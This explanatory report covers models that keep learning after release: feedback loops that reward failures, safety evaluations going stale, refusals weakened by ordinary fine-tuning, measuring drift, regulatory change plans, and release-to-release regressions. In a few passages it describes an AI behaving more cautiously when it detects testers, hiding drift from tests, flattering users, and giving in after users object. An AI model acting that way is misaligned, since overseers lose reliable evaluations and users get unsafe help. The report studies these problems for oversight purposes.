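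With self-judging, between 17% and 47% of the lessons were failures. A model may be bad at spotting the mistakes it tends to make. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found something similar in the much larger Gemini 3 Flash. When it compared a corrected answer with an uncorrected one, it chose correctly 88% of the time on problems it could fix alone, but 72% on problems it could fix only with feedback.

Failed lessons may not fully explain the decline. Under every judge except the true outcome, the model also retried attempts that the judge had rejected and trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts. Kongsilp did not test self-judging without these retries, so they may have contributed.

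The learning was also narrower than the scores suggest, since the model had mostly learned to press "Buy Now". Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model can unlearn such a simple habit after a few bad lessons, and in the lives that collapsed, it bought something only 4% of the time.

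### When the reader mistakes politeness for approval

A second small model, the reader, keeps the shopping model from having to judge itself. The reader is given the request and the user's reaction, but not what the shopping model did. Nightly training never changes the reader, so its standards can't slip along with the shopping model's. Version 1 worked fairly well with a user who reacted bluntly. Kongsilp then introduced a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without a word.

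In one case, the user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. Version 2 of the reader gave this reply the top score, and that night the model trained on the failed attempt.

Three of version 2's five lives collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, and none recovered. Each had learned from between one and three such polite goodbyes. A model that has learned not to buy anything fails more often, which gives users more failures to reply to politely. Failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of all the lessons in these three lives. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

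Version 3 first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, then whether the verdict is good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite goodbyes and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. The test was not fully independent, because the instructions for labelling version 3's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers message. Four of its five lives were between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had fallen to zero after learning from a single polite goodbye on the first night.

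The four good lives then declined as well, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Version 3 was so strict that it accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome judge. Having too few lessons seems a likely cause of the decline, although version 1's lives had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

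### When customers thank the agent for a failure

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tried version 3 on τ²-bench, an extension of the customer-service benchmark that Tablan and colleagues used for their banking agent. In τ²-bench, customers can't see the database where the agent changes bookings or orders, and they often thanked it sincerely after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a company rule. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

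Some arithmetic helps to explain how this happens. Let s be the share of tasks that the agent completes, a the share of completed tasks after which the reader hears approval, and b the same share for failed tasks. The share of lessons that are failures is then

(1 − s) · b / [s · a + (1 − s) · b]

Before any training, the reader heard approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, which looks like a useful difference. But an agent that completes only 100 of 1,000 tasks would get 50 good lessons and 54 bad ones. If the bad lessons make it worse, s falls and the next day's lessons contain an even larger share of failures. An agent that completed 900 tasks would get 450 good lessons and only 6 bad ones. (The two success rates are invented.)

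The reader detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of completed ones, so its verdicts were misleading. Some airline requests should be refused, and a customer who wrongly gets a refund is probably more grateful than one who is rightly refused. Even if an agent completed 90% of these tasks, training on the approved ones would give it 54 good examples and 30 bad ones for every 1,000 tasks.

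A model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4% on the exams after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. When it learned from true outcomes instead, it fell to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks, which are easier for small models. The model improved at those tasks but got worse at the exam's phone-support tasks, which it never practised. With only three runs for each kind of feedback, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference is clearer on the airline tasks, where all three runs that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%, while those that learned from reactions averaged 2%.

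### How much the failed lessons explain

Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every life with a larger share of failures scored lower. Leaving out the lives that learned from true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. Part of the correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures for the judge to accept.

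The first night gives better evidence, since all the lives started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a separate reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of the seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted a lesson and ended at 6, and the rest finished at 28 or above. Kongsilp did not assign the bad lessons at random, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A system that learns this way should probably start with lessons that someone has checked, because early on it has few other lessons to outweigh a bad one.

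### What stronger models would change

Self-distillation generally works better in larger models. Hübotter and colleagues found that, on programming problems, it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in a model with 1.5 billion weights but clearly better in the larger Qwen3 models. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar trend for a related method that learns from worked examples. It lagged behind ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. A small model may still benefit if a larger one helps train it. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) uses a larger model from the same family to write the training answers and discards the bad ones.

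These comparisons mostly used tasks whose answers software can check, and none of the models was close in size to current commercial ones. Li and colleagues also measured a decline in a 14-billion-weight model, so size doesn't guarantee a gain from users' comments.

Long training may cause problems that a single round does not reveal. In self-distillation, the model that has read the feedback acts as a teacher, and it normally changes along with the model it is teaching. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change without restraint, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never rose above 36%. Accuracy reached 49% with a frozen teacher and 51% with one that changed slowly. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) reviewed self-distillation in mathematics and found that its main failure was that the range of ways a model could reason gradually narrowed. Kleine Buening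 and colleagues made only two training passes over their 14,000 conversations, too few to show whether their gains would last through a year of updates.

A stronger agent would fail less often, so its users' approval would more often follow a real success. A stronger reader would help less than one might expect. Kongsilp used Qwen3-32B, a model more than 50 times the size of the reader, to write examples of awkward reactions and later label them. It labeled half of its own politely unhappy messages and half of its sarcastic ones as approval.

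All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and real ones are probably harder to learn from. Li and colleagues checked whether feedback was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% in logs of real conversations. The gap hardly changed when the researchers compared similar kinds of task.

A model can't learn more from users' replies than the users know, even if it interprets them perfectly. Users can tell whether an answer is too long or its tone suits them, and often whether a program runs, so their replies are useful for teaching those things. But they often can't judge whether a refund followed the rules or a program is secure. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on tool outputs and screen changes as well as users' replies, which adds some evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Kongsilp suggests also learning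 from later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking. An accountant who hasn't heard about the new write-off limit may thank the model for wrongly answering 500 euros. The correction might come months later in a letter from the tax office, and someone would then have to trace it back to the model's answer.

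## Safety tests and legal approval for models that change after release

Some of Kongsilp's small models stopped working after one night of training, so the previous day's scores no longer applied to them. Safety tests likewise apply only to the weights that the testers examined, and they stay useful only while users get those weights. Freezing the weights keeps the tests valid but leaves every known fault uncorrected. As a compromise for medical devices, US regulators approve specified changes before the manufacturer makes them.

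### How a test goes out of date

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the example of an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. If the developer freezes the weights, these findings hold until the next version. If CodeBot instead learns from every suggestion that users accept or reject, the test report describes the original weights, θ_0, while users get the updated weights, θ_1, θ_2 and so on.

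The article describes three ways the report could become wrong without anyone attacking CodeBot. In one, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. In another, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behaves more cautiously with testers than with ordinary users.

The remaining danger is that the model gradually refuses less. Users often object when CodeBot refuses something, and most of those who object are developers with legitimate work to do. A model trained on user satisfaction would learn to give in after an objection, because that usually pleases people. Giving in would also please attackers, so the training signal would be the same for both groups.

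CodeBot is hypothetical, and the article reports no experiment. It also says that the leading models don't yet learn this way at scale. But similar training has already changed models' behaviour quickly. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks in training helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, and Kleine Buening and colleagues changed a small model's style with 50 simulated replies.

Incidents would also be harder to trace. If a frozen CodeBot helped an attacker, investigators could send the same request to the same weights and study the result. If CodeBot had been learning for six months, they would first need the weights from the moment of the incident. They would then have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, later learning or both. Even naming the version would be difficult, because a model that changes a little with every conversation has no clear point at which it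 becomes a new version.

Frozen weights also let evidence about a model accumulate. A weakness that an outside researcher finds in March adds to what the testers found in January, because both studied the same model. If the model learned continually, the January result might no longer hold by March.

### The cost of freezing a fault

A fault in frozen weights is present in every copy until the developer replaces the model. An attacker can practise on a target that doesn't change, then use any wording that gets past the refusals against every copy. Overseers who learn of the weakness can ask the developer to add an instruction, filter the output or withdraw the model. An instruction may fail, a filter may block legitimate requests, and withdrawal takes the model away from everyone who was using it properly. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it went back to a version that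 also flattered people, and kept that one as ChatGPT's default for more than three months.

Learning during use wouldn't necessarily remove such a fault any sooner, because it might change the weights in the wrong direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also points out that developers can delete a harmful document from a store, but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The article compares this to brain surgery, which overstates the difficulty for a developer with saved checkpoints, who can restore an earlier version and lose only what the model has learned since.

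Freezing the weights also keeps only part of what users encounter the same. Claude Code got worse for weeks without any reported change to its models' weights, and a note planted in an agent's memory can change what the agent does from one session to the next. A test of the weights alone therefore covers less than its users may assume. A report on an agent should also record the system prompt, the tools, the settings and the contents of any memory store, and the report goes out of date when one of these changes substantially.

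### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Two papers from April 2026 found that further training on harmless material often weakens a model's safety, which supports the case for frozen weights. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on four ordinary datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage, they sent the models harmful requests from a standard collection and counted how often the models complied.

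Before training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of such requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 3.2%. The table shows averages over the four stages and three runs. These are only a rough guide because the results varied a good deal between stages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | Fine-tuning on selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
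| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 43.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 17.8% | 6.0% |

The last column shows the researchers' own remedy. For each training example i, they calculated

G_i = ‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i; θ)‖

where L is the model's error on the example. G_i is the length of the gradient, and it measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. Examples with a high G_i tended to be questions with very short answers, to which the original model would have replied at length. They did the most damage, apparently because they pulled the model back towards its state before safety training. The researchers trained on the fifth of the examples closest to the median G_i. Average scores on the tasks rose for the two Qwen models and hardly changed for Llama, but the selection added 51% to the computing.

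Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four open models to classify film reviews, sort news stories and solve school mathematics problems. Afterwards, a classifier judged 42% to 66% of their answers to harmful prompts unsafe, depending on the model. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of this the training caused. Bach and colleagues do report starting figures, which makes their evidence stronger.

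All of these models had between 4 and 9 billion weights, and the tests mostly used openly harmful requests. A commercial developer would normally add safety training after teaching a model something new, and could repair much of the damage that way. The developer would still have to test the repaired model, because neither round of training guarantees how the model will behave after both.

### An instrument for measuring drift

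To decide whether a model has drifted, a tester has to separate a real change from the ordinary variation in its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats this as a measurement problem, in which the test itself must be checked before its results are trusted.

The instrument has three sets of questions. Thirty ask whether the model would turn down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require, and another thirty ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these comes in six wordings. The third set contains 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies every answer, and the score for each set is the percentage of answers that count as aligned, meaning that they show the behaviour safety training aims for. Drift is the difference between two versions of a model:

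D = A_after − A_before

Kaplan had every model answer all the questions twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. For the questions about resources and influence, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons between rounds, the number expected by chance.

**Changes of known size.** Kaplan then caused drift on purpose. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each result with a model trained only on the correct answers. The comparison separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself, a sensible precaution because training on correct advice also did some damage. Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training on only the correct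 answers, but Kaplan had not planned that comparison in advance.

**The smallest change it can detect.** The instrument has an 80% chance of detecting a drift of

D_min = 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how much D would vary if someone repeated the test. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If 30 questions can detect a drift of 8 points, detecting 5 points takes 30 × (8/5)², or about 77. In practice, 30 questions detected drifts of between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the topic. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, so a tester who wants more precision should usually add questions before looking for a better classifier.

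The same reasoning casts doubt on many published figures. Suppose a study reports that the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two shares, the number of independent answers needed from each model is about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to roughly 4,000. Asking eight questions 500 times each wouldn't be enough, because answers to the same question tend to go wrong together.

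In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, the model trained on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower on average, a difference well within the noise. But its score on questions about resources and influence fell by about 18 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this drop.

Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The table shows the model's drift, in percentage points, on the questions about resources and influence.

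| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice would pass a test with reasoning on and fail badly with it off, although the weights are identical. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, about a paragraph or two, hid most of this model's drift, possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Companies often shorten reasoning to save time and money, and doing so after the safety tests could expose a fault that the tests had missed. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

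It isn't yet clear how well the instrument would work on commercial models. Both test models were small, and Kaplan measured his own changes to them rather than a provider's updates. His paper does cite a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name had stayed the same. A model could also defeat the instrument by recognising the questions as a test and hiding its drift. The questions did look like a test, but the models showed no less drift on those that looked most like one than on the others.

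### Four proposals for overseeing a model that learns

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on drift, logs of updates, separating the parts of a model that stay fixed from the parts that learn, and continuous certification. It acknowledges that none of these measures is fully developed. The experiments on fine-tuning and drift give some idea of how each would work.

A limit on drift would require a new evaluation whenever the model moved too far from the version that testers approved. It is hard to choose how to measure that movement. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to safety. Bach and colleagues build on earlier findings that refusals can collapse suddenly once the weights cross a boundary, so a small step near the boundary may do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Their measure of the safety margin, also taken from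 that earlier work, involves nudging the weights in many random directions (100 in their experiments) and testing the results, which takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

Peng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for not relying on weights alone. Each layer of a model multiplies its input h by its weights W. Leaving out a scaling factor, the change in the layer's output is approximately

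W_0 · Δh + ΔW · h_0

where W_0 and h_0 are the original values. A limit on ΔW controls the second term, but the first can still be large if the layer receives a different input. If every weight in the model stayed exactly the same, the same prompt would produce the same inputs throughout, so this is really a warning about small changes that build up from layer to layer. When the researchers restricted both the weights and the internal activity linked to refusals, the share of unsafe answers fell to between 10% and 24%. Restricting the weights alone also helped, but less.

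Limiting changes in the model's outputs isn't a safe choice either. The penalty in Bach and colleagues' experiment limited these changes but barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining option is to limit changes in measured behaviour, for example by setting a maximum fall in each of Kaplan's scores. Such limits come closest to what overseers care about, but a strict limit needs a long test. A 30-question test can detect a fall of 3.2 points, but detecting a fall of one point would take about 300 questions.

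Frequent updates also cause more false alarms. A developer that released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did, would run each test almost five times a day. At the usual 5% threshold, each score would signal drift about once every four days even if the model hadn't changed. The developer could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then need even more test questions to catch the same drift.

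Logs of updates would help investigators reconstruct which weights a user had and what the model had recently learned. They would be less useful for spotting problems in advance. In Bach and colleagues' experiment, the examples that weakened refusals most were ordinary questions with short answers, which nobody checking a log for harmful content would have picked out. OpenAI had complete records of its own training and still took months to trace the goblins to a reward. For a product that learns from conversations, a detailed log would also store much of what users typed.

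Nobody knows how to confine safety to particular weights, so a developer cannot protect it simply by freezing those weights and letting the rest learn. Kaplan trained only adapters, as did Bach and colleagues in their four-stage experiment. The models' behaviour changed even though their main weights did not, because an adapter can override the effect of the main weights. Keeping each task's adapter from overlapping with the others helped somewhat. With that method, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16.5% of harmful requests, compared with 36.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer can also remove the adapters and get back exactly the model that testers approved. A separate frozen model could check the learning model's answers and would continue to apply the same standards, although it might not recognise new kinds of failure.

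Continuous testing removes the need to rely on an old report. But a model that learns from its conversations could also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without getting safer. A developer that collects data in batches can leave the test conversations out. If the model learned from each conversation as it happened, the developer would need a way to switch off learning during tests, and the model might behave differently from the one people use. Outside testers would also need lasting access to the model, whereas a government institute can now test a single version and write its report.

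The Oxford article suggests that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could reduce the work of continuous testing. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check after each update whether all 50 were intact. Kaplan's measurements give this idea some support. Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even at levels where reasoning kept the change from showing in its answers. But training on correct advice alone had already shifted the measure of power-seeking, by about twice as much as the harmful advice then added. An alarm based on that measure would go off after many harmless updates, so it could prompt a closer look but couldn't show that a model had become dangerous.

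### Medical devices: approving a change in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be a heavy burden for makers of software that improves with new data, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

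The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The document is guidance and doesn't bind manufacturers, though the law behind it does. The FDA's version of August 2025, issued under the same title, keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the manufacturer expects from it. It should cover only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
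- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. Let f be the rate of false alarms and s the sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects. The plan allows an update if

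f_new < f_0 and s_new ≥ s_0 − z

where f_0 and s_0 belong to the original device and z is a small margin agreed in advance. The manufacturer must also show that the results aren't due to chance. If the original device detected 95% of emergencies and the margin were 2 points, an update that detected 94% and gave clearly fewer false alarms could go ahead. (The FDA leaves the figures blank, so these are invented.) The manufacturer would update the label, tell users and keep a record of the change.

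The manufacturer compares every update with the original device, so the total loss stays within 2 points however many updates there are. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, small losses could add up unnoticed. To adopt the manufacturer's rule, developers of language models would need to do little more than keep the approved version and test each update against it.

The FDA also gives examples of changes that need a new authorisation despite the plan. Suppose the retrained software can predict instability before it begins. That might well save lives, but the manufacturer would need a new authorisation to advertise it, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the change, but the manufacturer must apply again because it has to judge the results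 against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A manufacturer that releases such a change without a new authorisation is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

A plan can cover updates that software makes without a person approving each one. The FDA treats these updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go. It also accepts plans in which devices at different hospitals learn different things, provided the plan explains which local conditions justify a change. The questions it wants manufacturers to consider include how they will notice worse results in particular groups of patients and when they will return devices to an earlier version.

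This works because a patient monitor has one job, and two numbers measure most of what matters in an update. A general-purpose language model has many uses, and an update meant to improve one may damage another that nobody thought to test. A developer could write a sensible plan for a narrow change, such as a yearly update of tax limits with a fixed set of other tests. It would struggle to write one for a model that learns from its users, because it couldn't describe in advance what they would teach it.

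### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit assessment and medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Two provisions of the Act, as adopted in 2024, cover high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market.

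Article 15(4) requires providers to design systems in a way that eliminates or reduces as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the systems later learn from. For instance, if a credit system wrongly rejected people from one district and then learned only from the loans it had approved, its new data would not show that the rejected people would have repaid, so it would contain nothing to correct the error. The provider has to address such feedback loops whether or not it told anyone in advance that the system would change.

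Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A lender could therefore retrain its credit system every month under a documented plan, but would probably need a new assessment if it began using the system to screen job applicants.

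A change the provider planned under Article 43(4) can still violate Article 15(4) if it lets the system learn from its own biased outputs. Neither article deals directly with the loss of refusals that CodeBot illustrates, and an ordinary coding assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk anyway.

The European plan resembles the American one but usually gets less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so no authority has to approve the planned changes beforehand. Medical devices that already need independent assessment under EU product law are an exception.

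The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of these requirements were due to take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, which contain Article 15. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, which National Law Review says include medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention section 5, which contains Article 43, but that article will have little effect until the requirements apply.

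Other parts of the Act already apply, and the whole law will take effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The newest rules include bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

The most important duties for updated language models are those on providers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. General-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment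 before release, so the Act has no equivalent of Article 43(4) for them.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run and includes any later training by the same provider, even after release. A company that retrained its model every few hours would therefore not be releasing a new model each time, but it would have to keep its documentation and risk assessments up to date.

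The guidelines have a different rule for a company that modifies someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This spares small businesses paperwork for minor adjustments, but computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan's fine-tuning on 6,000 medical answers used a tiny fraction of the original computing. When all the answers were harmful, it still lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on resources and influence from 83% to 45% with reasoning off.

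## Carrying corrections into the next release

A developer that freezes its models can fix their weights only in the next release. The new training for that release can undo an earlier fix or weaken something that used to work. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) looked for such losses in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* by sending the same harmful requests to two generations of models from four companies.

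### The same requests to eight releases

The first phase covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. The second covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 requests for help with illegal activities, disinformation or unethical behaviour, half with an image and half in text only. Raters scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it, and gave 82,256 ratings in all.

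The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests that got a harmful answer:

ASR = successful attacks / all attacks

| Models | All requests | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19%, then 27% | 9%, then 27% | 30%, then 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 9%, then 19% | 5%, then 19% | 12%, then 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Large | 62%, then 55% | 61%, then 50% | 63%, then 60% |
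| Qwen VL Plus, then Omni | 39%, then 34% | 47%, then 35% | 31%, then 33% |

The rate rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. The paper gives these percentage-point changes as "+8%" and so on. Claude's rate roughly doubled, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the safest of the newer models. GPT's rise came entirely from requests with images.

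The size of these changes is uncertain. The table follows the paper's appendix, but the main text gives different rates for the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3% and GPT-4o between 4% and 7%. By those rates, GPT and Claude worsened even more, and Qwen did not improve. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12. A stricter second panel could have made the increases look larger, though it wouldn't explain why Pixtral improved.

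The results show that a newer model can be easier to misuse than the one it replaces, but they don't explain why. Ford and colleagues had access to the models only through the companies' APIs, so they couldn't see the training data or distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effect of a safety filter. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Developers try to reduce needless refusals of harmless requests, and the greater ease of misuse may be partly a side effect of that effort.

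Two versions per family are also too few to show a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, found three families that got worse in the middle version and then improved in the newest. Comparing only the first and last versions would have suggested steady improvement. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks on Google's open Gemma models succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4, though with only three runs per model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new agents from nine families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke rules less in five families and more in four.

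OpenAI has measured the same thing in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used an automatic grader to count faults in real conversations. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore lost all of GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1. Training may not be the only cause, because OpenAI also changed system prompts while each model was in use.

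### What a developer can keep

A developer has at least six ways to carry a correction past a change of weights, and most of them work best in combination.

| What the developer keeps | What it preserves | What it can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired rewards and data | The removal of a known cause | The repair comes too late for models already in training | Finding the cause |
| Users' conversations | Real mistakes, in the setting where they happened | Conversations that users don't share | Privacy, and sorting good corrections from bad ones |
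| Written principles | A statement of the intended behaviour | Anything nobody thought to write down | Training and testing each model on the text |
| Tests built from past failures | The ability to notice a known fault | New forms of the fault | Running the tests on every candidate |
| Notes and instructions | The exact wording of a correction | Its effect, if the new model reads it differently | Space in the context, and checking that each one still helps |
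| Old weights | The whole earlier model, faults included | Access, once the developer stops serving the model | Keeping old models in service |

Repairing the reward or the data is the only one of the six that removes the cause, but the repair can come too late for the next model. GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit because its training began before OpenAI found that the reward was causing it. A developer can also weaken a repair by adding something new, as when OpenAI's thumbs-up reward diluted the one that had limited GPT-4o's flattery.

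OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports alignment improvements ranging from how pretraining data is chosen to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since OpenAI changed many things at once, the comparison can't show which changes helped.

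### Keeping conversations and writing down principles

Developers can search the conversations they keep for faults and corrections. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to ask users whether it may train models on their chats and coding sessions. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree, or 30 days if they decline. Five years is long enough for a complaint about one model to influence several of its successors. Business and API customers have separate terms.

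Conversations become less useful with age. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often newer models would misbehave. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, so age probably isn't the only reason for the difference.

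The conversations that developers keep also leave out many users. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models, and excluded the Enterprise version and conversations with attached files. If an accountant at a firm with an Enterprise subscription had corrected the write-off limit, that correction would not have been included. Even when a developer keeps such a correction, someone has to find it and check that 800 euros is right.

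With written principles, developers don't have to extract a rule from millions of chats. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. The text doesn't depend on any particular weights, so a developer can use it to write training examples and grade answers for every later model. Publishing it also helps users tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a design decision.

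A principle affects a model's weights only through training, and a developer has to test whether the training worked. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o, it had already written that its models shouldn't flatter people, but it had no test for flattery. Written principles also suit general conduct better than facts. Nobody would put one country's write-off limit in a constitution, and a model can't learn the limit from a principle such as "give current information".

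### Testing for old faults

A developer can turn each known failure into a test and run it on every new model. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that testers found in earlier models. These tests are useful for checking whether an old attack still works, but they don't reliably predict how a new model will behave in general.

Williams and colleagues compared such tests with a method that replays real conversations. OpenAI takes a conversation h, up to and including one of the user's messages, and deletes the old model's answer. The candidate model, with weights θ′, writes a new answer from

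π_θ′(y | h)

An automatic grader then checks the new answers for known faults. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will show that fault after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on real answers to see how accurate the forecast was.

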